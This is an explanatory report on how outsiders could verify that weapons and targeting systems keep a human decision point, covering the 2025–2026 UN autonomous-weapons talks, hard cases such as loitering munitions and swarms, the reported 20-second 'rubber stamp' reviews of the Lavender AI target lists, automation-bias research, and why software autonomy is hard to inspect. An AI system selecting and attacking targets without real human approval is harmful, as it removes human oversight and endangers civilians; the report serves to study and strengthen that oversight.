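# Verifying that weapons software and command systems keep a human decision point

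## Promises of human control and what it means to verify them

Many governments have promised that a person will decide before one of their weapons attacks, and some nuclear-armed states have made a similar promise about launching nuclear weapons. Verifying such a promise means finding evidence that would satisfy someone outside the armed force that the person is present and actually makes the decision. This is difficult. Suppose two armed drones have the same airframe, camera, radio link and missile. One fires only when an operator at a ground station commands it. The other has extra software that lets it pick out a vehicle, match it to a list of target types, and fire. An observer who photographs both on the runway can't tell which is which. Watching them attack may not help much either, since the missile leaves the rail in the same way whether an operator or the software triggers the launch.

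In *AI Verification*, a study of how to check compliance with arms control on AI, Mittelsteadt (2021) says verification is difficult partly because algorithms run without leaving visible markers. An outsider could ask to see a drone's software, the records of its past attacks, or proof that a named officer approved each one. Military secrecy is an obstacle to all of these requests, and a determined state could forge some of the evidence.

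### Who or what decides to fire

A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon whose attacks a person commands from a distance, such as a drone that waits for its operator. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against a target or a defined group of targets. A drone may make several engagements on one flight, some with a person's approval and some without, so a promise about human control is best read as a promise about individual engagements.

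Many real systems fall between the two drones. A machine may find the target, track it, recommend an attack and then wait. Soldiers and diplomats describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking. A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only after that person approves, while a weapon with a person on the loop attacks unless that person stops it.

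The quickest way to tell an in-the-loop weapon from an on-the-loop weapon is to ask what happens if the person does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has failed or because forty alerts have arrived in a minute. An in-the-loop weapon does not fire, because it has a human decision point, a step that the attack cannot get past unless an identified person acts to approve it. An on-the-loop weapon has no such step and goes ahead with the attack, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the definition above, however attentive its supervisor is.

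### Hashes and digital signatures

Proposals for checking human control lean heavily on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. Because the code does not reveal the file, a government could give foreign inspectors the hash of its drone's firing software without showing them the software. If the inspectors return a year later and the software then on the drone gives the same hash, it is the same software. Mittelsteadt proposes hashing for roughly this purpose, to protect software that inspectors have already examined. A matching hash does not show that the software was acceptable in the first place, and it helps only if the inspectors know that the file they hashed is the one the drone actually runs.

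A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The signer's device combines the message with the key to produce a code, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code matches both the key and the message. The check fails if even one word of the message has changed. An operator's console might sign the order to attack a particular target, so that an investigator could later confirm that the order came from a device holding that operator's key. The signature would not prove that the operator pressed the button, because a colleague may have borrowed the card that stores the key, or a program may have been signing orders by itself.

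### How much evidence is enough

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Mittelsteadt takes this definition from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and other UN bodies, and notes that computer scientists use the same word for analysing whether software behaves as expected. A programmer might prove that a drone's targeting code meets its specification, but if the specification lets the drone fire by itself, the proof does not show that a promise of human control is being kept.

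No verification scheme detects every violation. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and money can find a way to deceive its inspectors, and so adopts a standard from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator and former Deputy Secretary of Defense. If the other side exceeded a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", Nitze wanted to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

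Under that standard, noticing a violation and responding to it must together take less time than the violator needs to benefit from it. The standard also allows small breaches. It is fairly easy to meet for missiles, because a state that wants a hundred extra missiles has to build them, which is slow.

Human control is hard to verify because violations vary widely in military significance and can happen quickly. A single drone that fires once without human approval may kill people and break the law but give its owner little military advantage. Removing the approval step from a whole fleet on the first night of a war could give a large advantage, and the change might take no longer than a software update. Inspectors who visit twice a year would discover it only after the fleet had used that advantage.

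Checks that fall short of Nitze's standard can still discourage violations. Mittelsteadt treats this as a second goal of verification, since a government that cannot judge how likely it is to be caught has a reason to hold back from breaking its promise. Verification of human control will probably have to aim in large part at this more modest goal.

A confidence-building measure is less demanding than verification. It is a voluntary or agreed step, such as a notification or an exchange of data, that reduces suspicion without establishing whether anyone complies. If the owner of the two drones publishes a manual that requires an operator's command for every shot, its neighbours may well relax a little, but they still do not know which of the two drones they are looking at.

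Accountability, unlike verification, concerns who is answerable for a particular attack and what happens to them. An army can hold its own officers to account in a closed court martial without other states learning of it. Inspectors can also establish that a state broke its promise without anyone being punished. One good record of an attack might serve both accountability and verification, but a military judge may be allowed to see parts of it that a foreign inspector cannot.

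### Who would do the checking

So far, "outsider" has meant anyone outside the chain of command. These outsiders want to know different things and start from very different positions.

| Checker | What it needs to know | What it has to begin with |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Whether the other side's forces could drop human approval, on what scale and how fast | Its own intelligence services, and no reason to take anyone's word |
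| Treaty body (an international organization that would hold evidence, inspect and investigate) | Whether each member keeps the agreed rule, by a method that treats members alike | Whatever access the treaty grants |
| National legislature | Whether the armed forces follow the government's stated policy | Powers to question ministers and, in some countries, to see secret papers |
| Software supplier | Whether the customer keeps to the contract, for instance a ban on firing without approval | Full knowledge of its own code, often very little of what the customer has built around it |
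| Public | Whether the promise is true, and who answers when an attack goes wrong | Published policy, journalism, leaks, sometimes wreckage |

The rival state is the hardest to satisfy, because it will not accept assurances and the evidence that would convince it is what its adversary least wants to hand over. A legislature has an easier time because it can hear its own side's secrets, but it has to keep track of what the current promise is. The American policy, for example, is set out in a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

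Evidence that satisfies one verifier may be useless to another. A classified briefing might satisfy a committee of legislators that a person had approved every drone strike last year, but a rival general would want to know whether a person will approve every strike next year.

### Where the international rules stand

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons yet, so there is no treaty body to verify compliance. Talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and adds a protocol for each kind of weapon, as it did for blinding lasers in 1995. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block any decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts had the task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). This wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

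*Rolling text* (2025) is the draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) as of 18 December 2025. It describes such a system as a combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. A system still fits this description if a person sets the target parameters in advance. To keep the use of these weapons lawful, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve this, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

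The draft contains almost no provisions for verification. It requires no inspections or declarations and creates no international body. States may share their practices on legal reviews of new weapons, taking into account national security and commercial secrecy, and each state investigates its own incidents.

The most important term in the drafting history for verification is traceability, the property that lets somebody reconstruct afterwards which data, software steps and human orders led to an attack. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, participants in a January consultation noted that the December draft omitted the term, which earlier drafts had included. It was back by the summer, and in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged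 states to keep a paragraph of the new draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, and Human Rights Watch found that all four terms had been removed from the final version, along with references to design and development. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a wire story relaying a Washington Post investigation, attributes the changes to American and Russian diplomats, who spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. According to the story, they also removed a provision that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. That provision was the closest thing in the draft to a human decision point.

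The adopted text still affirms that people must be in control, but the wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), lists the other elements that were kept: operation under a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, time and area, a means of stopping the weapon where feasible, and the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. A state can accept all of these without committing to any particular approval step or to keeping a record of one.

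The definition also changed in a way that affects what a checker would have to find out. Before the report was adopted, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that a system's intended purpose or primary function does not count. The United Nations transcript of that session also records him saying that a system's capability is what matters. On that reading, the second of the two drones appears to be autonomous even if its owner has never let it fire by itself, and no record of past attacks could show otherwise. But the adopted text, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the moment. So a checker may need to know both what the software could do and what people did during the attack.

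The elements then went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Support for binding rules was broad by then. In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with the United States and Russia opposed. At the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, Jurist reported.

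The consensus rule let a minority determine the final text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts the last night of drafting. At around two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

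The expert group will meet for ten days in each of 2027 and 2028, beginning on 1 March 2027. It reports to the parties in 2028 and is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The United States had asked for a non-binding document with a first version by the end of 2029, while seven states, including Austria and Brazil, had wanted a draft protocol within a year. The decision endorses the September elements but does not settle either side's main point. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward", while Løvold called it a setback. Løvold's description seems fairer on the question of binding force, since a protocol in 2028 would still need the consent of both governments that resisted one in 2026.

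The published accounts of the two documents do not mention international verification. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch's summary of the September elements covers the definition, the applicable law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but does not mention inspection or an outside body. 日本時事新聞 lists the group's new tasks as examining how existing humanitarian law applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. A binding protocol would not necessarily include checks either, since some arms treaties have none.

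A government that wanted verification could try to raise it under the heading of measures that help implementation, but it would meet resistance. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states themselves should decide the forms and methods of human control. Before joining the consensus in September, Turkey stated for the record that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use or requiring states to share source code.

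## What counts as a human decision point

The short definition of a human decision point distinguishes the two drones on the runway, but it doesn't settle arguments about real weapons. A government might say that a general approved every attack in a valley by sending out drones to destroy whatever armour they found there. It might also point to a sergeant who pressed "approve" 1,400 times in one shift. Both are identifiable people who acted, but few people would say that either decided on each attack.

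### An exact definition

An engagement has a human decision point, in the full sense, when it meets five conditions:

- Person: an identified individual with the authority to do so approves the engagement by a deliberate act.
- Target: the approval covers one target, or one group of targets that people have picked out themselves.
- Information: before acting, that individual has evidence that could lead them to refuse, and the evidence is more than the machine's own conclusion.
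- Time: the individual has long enough to use the evidence, and the attack follows soon enough that the evidence still holds.
- Necessity: the weapon could not have made the attack without the approval.

The target condition follows the Geneva talks, where delegations argued about how loosely to define a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair recorded the understanding that people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A category from which the system picks its own targets does not qualify. Norway had given examples three days earlier, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a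 particular road is a specific group because its members are together in one place at one time, while "enemy vehicles" describes only a trait.

Norway went further, saying that three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not form a specific group either. There is little reason to go that far when checking human control, because someone who has examined all three combatants can approve three engagements.

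The time condition covers two intervals. The first runs from when the evidence reaches the person to when they approve the attack, and it limits how carefully they can look. The second runs from the approval to the attack, and the facts may change during it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. An approval that was sound while the soldiers were aboard would no longer be valid. Singapore's delegate similarly said in the September debate that an operator can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot keep them from changing, since the weather may turn or the enemy may move. An approval therefore needs an expiry time, which might be days for a bunker and seconds for a bus.

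Some delegations wanted people to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. Israel objected that the critical judgment is over once a person has determined the target. China pointed out that armies have used weapons that their victims set off since the First World War, and that no operator could know the moment in advance. An expiry time avoids most of this dispute because the person does not have to choose the exact second. A landmine still does not meet the definition, because nobody approves an attack on the particular person who steps on it.

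Like the Geneva definition as the chair read it, the necessity condition depends on what the weapon could do. If an operator approved all 500 attacks that a drone made last year, but the drone would have fired without approval, then none of those attacks had a human decision point. The condition also has to hold for every way of firing the weapon, including a maintenance mode, a second console and any program that can send the approval message by itself.

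### Activation, vetoes and responsibility

Three other human roles resemble a decision point: switching the weapon on, having the power to stop it, and answering for the result. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) adapts a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that helps to distinguish them. The last two columns of the table below apply the definition to the scale.

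| Level | Division of work | If the person does nothing | Human decision point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person finds and selects the target and starts the attack | No attack | Yes |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | No attack | Yes, given enough information and time |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | No attack | Yes, given enough information and time |
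| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Attack | No, only a veto |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on goals that people set beforehand | Attack | No, only activation |

Activating a weapon can be a serious decision, but the person makes it without knowing what the weapon will hit. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, regard this as the core problem: the surroundings trigger the weapon, so its user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. Limits set in advance reduce the danger, but the user still lacks that knowledge and choice. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the September session, praised a draft paragraph under which only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters. Even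 under such a rule, the weapon may still attack within those parameters without further human approval.

A veto lets a person stop a particular attack, but only if they notice the problem in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a veto for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. Their general rule is stricter than the definition here, because they want levels 1 and 2 as the default and would allow level 3, where the program selects and the person approves, only as an internationally agreed exception.

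People can be responsible for an attack even if no one decided to carry it out. Under the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), states and individuals were responsible at all times, so a commander might have to answer for an attack that no person approved. A minister can therefore say "our officers remain fully responsible" without claiming that anyone approves attacks.

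### Hard cases

A loitering munition circles over an area for a long time, waiting for targets to appear. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) cites the Israeli-made Harpy as an example. Suppose a crew releases one over a 20 km by 20 km area of countryside to attack air-defence radars. The crew has chosen a place and a type of target, but nobody has chosen the particular radar it hits two hours later, so the release was an activation. If the same munition sent back a picture and waited for someone to approve the attack on that radar, the engagement would have a human decision point.

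Defenders of area release say the commander made the decision during planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, and object that it helps little with targets of opportunity, which planners did not know about. The objection is strong for a mobile radar that drives into the area after launch. It is weaker if planners had already located every radar there and the munition can attack only those, but in that case they have approved a list of particular radars and the munition is no longer really searching for targets.

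When a drone loses its radio link before impact, the attack still has a human decision point if an operator recently approved that specific target. Suppose an operator watches a truck through the drone's camera and orders an attack, then jamming cuts the link four seconds before the drone hits the truck. The decision point is intact because the approval was for that truck and was only seconds old, just as it is for a missile that nobody can recall. If the link fails while the drone is still searching and the software then picks a truck, no human has approved the target. The case is harder if the approved truck passes out of sight behind a building and the software locks on to a similar truck on the other side. Unless the drone can establish that this is the same truck, the software has made a new selection. A sensible rule would let the drone finish the attack only while it keeps an unbroken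 track on the approved target and the approval has not expired.

In its statement of 4 September, Turkey said it understands the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorized earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". A drone flying home without a link raises no difficulty, but self-protection might if it includes firing at whoever is shooting at the drone.

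One approval for a swarm of 200 drones can be a human decision point. An engagement may be against a defined group, so an officer who has identified a convoy of Norwegian tanks can approve one attack on it and let the software decide which drone attacks which tank. If the officer instead sends the drones across a district to attack any armoured vehicle, there may be up to 200 engagements, none with a human decision point. If an officer looks at 200 separate targets on a screen for a minute and approves them all, that averages 0.3 seconds per target. The approval is valid only if somebody with authority had already examined each target, in which case the decision happened during that earlier examination.

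Amoroso and Tamburrini treat swarming, loitering and learned decision-making as strong reasons for more human control, because each can make the weapon less predictable.

A prompt that approves an attack by default when time runs out fails the necessity condition, because it gives the operator only a time-limited veto. This is true even if the operator presses "yes" before the deadline 99 times in 100, since the attack would have gone ahead anyway. Changing the default to refusal fixes the problem, because the attack then can't go ahead unless the operator approves it.

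There is a serious argument for default approval when a missile is seconds away from a ship, because waiting for a person may kill everyone aboard. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would exempt strictly defensive systems of this kind, provided that the systems wait for a human decision until safety compels an automatic response. The exemption would never cover attacks on people. It is defensible, but a government that relies on it should say that the system has no human decision point in those last seconds.

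The hardest case is a target list that software compiles and an officer approves item by item, spending a few seconds on each. A named officer approves each particular target, and nothing happens without that approval. The only doubt is whether the officer has enough information and time, and published standards disagree most on those two conditions.

### What the commander and operator must do

Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard, partly in opposition to the US directive of the time, which distinguished weapons by whether an operator "selects" the target but did not explain what selecting involves. It was unclear whether the operator must move a cursor over an image, whether saying "Go" is enough when the screen shows only one target, and whether a conscious decision alone could count with a brain-computer interface.

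Their answer divides the work between a commander and an operator, who may be the same person. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians, weigh the military gain against civilian harm and apply the other rules of war, "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Without that information, the commander must hold fire. The operator must have control so firm that unintended engagements are nearly impossible, and must refuse to use a system that does not provide it. A treaty might also require an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to start the attack, and a separate one to select the target if it is at all unclear which target is meant. Neither the commander nor the operator could escape responsibility by blaming the equipment.

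Taken literally, the ban on preprocessing would exclude a great deal, including thermal cameras, which process heat into a picture, and radar, whose operators see only processed data. The useful part of the standard is that commanders should be able to disagree with the machine on evidence of their own. Video of a vehicle with a gun barrel gives them such evidence, even if software sharpened the image, but a box on a map labelled "tank, 94 per cent" does not. The information condition in the definition above adopts this weaker version of the standard.

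Turkey refused to accept constant direct control at every phase, and its statement added that references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. Its refusal of constant control conflicts less with Gubrud and Altmann's position than the wording suggests. They want a human decision for each use of force, which does not require constant control. A drone could take off, navigate and search by itself and still wait for approval before it fires. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites a 2020 report by the expert group for a similar point, that effective human control need not mean direct manual control.

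The disagreement is about the moment of attack. It is unclear under Turkey's wording whether the attack itself can happen in a phase without direct control. If it can, a weapon that attacks by itself within authorized limits would satisfy Turkey's reading, but Gubrud and Altmann would prohibit it. A checker would have to ask any government that promises control in Turkey's terms whether it allows such attacks.

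### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known dispute about hurried approvals concerns the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system that the army had used to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had flagged someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

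A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) also cited a reported error rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, if Lavender marked 1,000 people, about 100 of them would be marked by mistake. Checking the target's sex could catch only the women among them, because it does not show whether a man is a fighter. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift.

The military disputes this picture, saying that the system's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. According to its reply, quoted in The Conversation, "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the relevant definitions under international law. The same article cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

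Both accounts could be partly true, since the military describes what analysts must do and the anonymous sources describe what some of them did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and asks whether anyone analyses and vets the target between the machine's initial assessment and its handover to the team that handles the strike. A final check of 20 seconds might be reasonable if another analyst had already spent two hours on the file, but if nobody had, it was the entire review. The published testimony suggests that this was the case for at least some officers early in the war, but it can't establish how common the practice was.

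Three conditions of the definition are largely undisputed: an officer approved the strike, the target was a particular person, and the machine did not launch the bombing by itself. The dispute is about how much information and time the officer had. A government could truthfully say that a human approved every target even if the approval was a formality.

Later critics have objected to the formality itself. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. If Ben Daniel is right, many individual approvals can make a campaign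 harder to question, and a verification scheme that only counts approvals would contribute to this.

### Why people approve what the machine suggests

An officer with enough time and information may still accept a machine's suggestion without questioning it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The December 2025 draft asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Puscas treats over-trust and under-trust as inherent risks of working with autonomous systems and says AI makes both worse. On-screen explanations may help the operator, but they also complicate the interface.

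The effect can be large. In an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced events needing a response, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

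Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in national security with a far larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human or an AI, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course that takes operators from no knowledge to a little could therefore make their approvals worse.

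An experiment on doctors suggests that more thorough training does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, an average of more than twelve minutes per case, and could consult recommendations from a chatbot. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. That group scored about 73 per cent, while the group with sound recommendations scored about 85 per cent.

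None of the participants in these experiments was a soldier approving a real attack. A soldier might be more careful because lives depend on the decision, or less careful after a week of poor sleep and several hundred earlier targets. We therefore can't estimate a targeting cell's error rate from these experiments, but they make it unsafe to assume that a person who could have refused would have done so when the machine was wrong.

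### Measuring whether a review is real

The time a reviewer spends on each decision is the easiest evidence to collect about their thinking, which cannot be observed directly. It exposes the worst cases, since an officer who approves a ten-page file in three seconds has not read it. Longer times prove much less, because the officer may have been on the telephone, and an army that expects an audit can make the "approve" button wait for a minute. Short times can also mislead. A drone crew that has watched a house since dawn may need one second to answer the final prompt. Time should therefore be measured from when the evidence reached the person, which a log of prompts alone will not record.

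The rejection rate looks more informative, since a unit that has approved 10,000 suggestions and refused none is either very lucky in its software or not looking. But the rate means little without knowing how often the machine is wrong. Let *e* be the share of the machine's suggestions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The rejection rate is then

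*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Lavender's reported error rate was 10 per cent. At that rate, a perfect reviewer, who rejects every wrong target and no correct one, has a rejection rate, *r*, of 10 per cent. A reviewer who rejects one suggestion in ten at random has the same *r* but lets through nine out of ten mistakes. An auditor who saw only *r* could not tell the two reviewers apart, and a commander who set a quota for rejections would encourage reviewers to reject at random.

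A tester can measure *d* directly by planting errors, because the tester then knows which suggestions are wrong. The tester adds false targets to the queue, each with evidence of the error in its file that a careful reader would notice, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners examine. Planting some targets known to be valid would measure *f* and reveal whether a reviewer is rejecting everything to look careful.

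If a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors in a test, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the reviewer misses fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. Showing a miss rate below one in a hundred with the same confidence takes about 300 planted errors and no misses. Pooling results across a unit makes these numbers easier to reach but can hide a careless individual.

Planted errors have practical drawbacks that the other measures lack. A false target that gets through could lead to a real strike, so the tester needs a reliable block later in the process or has to run the test in an exercise, where operators who recognize the exercise will take more care than usual. A state that runs its own tests could warn its crews, and foreign inspectors could not easily design realistic false targets without learning how the state builds its target files. Planted errors are probably the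 best available measure of real review for a legislature or an inspector general, who can see the files, but a rival state would mostly have to take the result on trust.

All three measures describe a person or unit over many decisions, so they can't show that an officer with an excellent score was thinking when approving a particular strike.

### What a record can and cannot show

Gubrud and Altmann think it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, but believe that a trail of evidence could make a false account hard to construct. The record they suggest includes the data on the operator's screen, video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands that the console received, and codes for the accountable operator and commander. The table assumes that such a record exists and that nobody has altered it. Whether it stays unaltered depends on how the armed force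 makes and seals it.

| Part of the definition | What a record can show | What a record cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Whose key or code the console accepted, and with video, whose hands were on the controls | That the person had not lent out the key where no camera was watching, or was free to refuse |
| Target | Which object or group the approval covered, and which one the weapon aimed at | That people picked out the group themselves, if software drew it up before the record begins |
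| Information | What was on the screen before the approval | That the person looked at it, understood it or gave it any weight |
| Time to decide | The interval between the evidence appearing and the approval | What the person did during that interval |
| Time until the attack | The interval between the approval and the shot | That the facts had not changed in between, unless sensors kept recording the target |
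| Necessity | That an approval came before this particular attack | That the weapon could not have attacked without one |

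## Why human control is hard to see from outside

An armed force may keep a good record of every attack and show it to nobody. A rival state then has to rely on what it can watch, overhear or pick up from the battlefield, and many specialists doubt that this could ever be enough to verify human control. Such doubts have damaged treaties before. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) recalls that verifiability was a major point of contention in the debate before the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used the problem as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control.

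### The case against verification

The argument that nobody can verify human control has five premises:

1. The same hardware can attack under remote control or by itself.
2. The difference between the two lies in software, which an observer cannot see.
3. The owner can change the software after an inspection.
4. The orders and doctrine that govern the weapon's use are secret, and commanders can change them overnight.
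5. Armed forces will not let foreigners read their weapons' code.

The best-known official statement of this problem comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), the commission wrote, "Arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". It saw "no feasible technical manner" for states to show one another whether particular weapons are autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and states would probably refuse because of the risk to their systems' security.

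The commission that made this judgement closed in 2021, and its advice was not binding. The US government opposed binding rules in 2026, but not necessarily because it thinks they cannot be verified, so it is unclear whether it still agrees with the commission. The commission had other reasons for opposing a ban, including that there was no agreed definition and that it expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty. It also wanted the United States to look for a technical solution, and suggested that weapons might produce records that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check.

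A weapon's hardware usually doesn't show whether a human is in control, but there are exceptions. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. A cheap drone that only relays video to its pilot has no such setting, because it has no computer that could recognize a target such as a truck. That may soon change. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian companies are developing add-on modules that consist of a compact chip, its software and sometimes a camera. The modules fit many existing aircraft, from small drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera to long-range strike drones.

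A weapon's software is hard to see from outside. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one, and that an observer who can see a vehicle's sensors still can't see its algorithm. A small change in code may also be enough to remove the human decision point. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone. Its operator locks on to a target, and the onboard software then steers the drone into it even if the link fails. To make the Molniya attack by itself, a programmer would have to add a routine for choosing the target, but could leave the airframe, the camera and the steering code unchanged.

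Changes made after an inspection are the most serious difficulty, because a software update can quickly reach a whole force. Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack autonomously. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that continuous monitoring, or functions fixed in the hardware, might reduce the problem, but both need the owner's cooperation.

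If a weapon can fire with or without human approval, removing the human decision may not require new code, since a commander can tell crews to change the setting. The commission complained that Russia and China had published nothing like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and that their procedures were secret "if they exist at all". But a published directive would only partly reassure a rival, because a classified order could waive it.

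Scharre and Lamberth think states might decide that the benefits of opening their military software to inspectors outweigh the exposure, and they point to earlier treaties with intrusive inspections. The claim that armed forces will never do this is a political forecast, and similar forecasts have been wrong.

Even if all five premises hold, they imply only that an outsider can't certify a weapon before its use, which is a narrower conclusion than "unverifiable". An outsider might still discover afterwards that a weapon attacked without human approval. Altmann accepts the narrower conclusion and bases a verification scheme on after-the-fact records.

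### Telling missiles apart

Some weapons that look very similar from outside have a physical difference that an instrument can detect. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons that pass through the missile's casing, so inspectors could hold a detector outside and tell from the neutron pattern which missile it was.

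The test worked because the neutrons came from the warheads. To make an SS-20 pass as an SS-25, the Soviet Union would have had to interfere with the payload, which would have defeated much of the purpose of keeping an SS-20. An approval step in a drone's software emits nothing comparable. The drone's processor draws power and warms up when it analyses a picture, but a remotely operated drone may run the same recognition software to help its operator.

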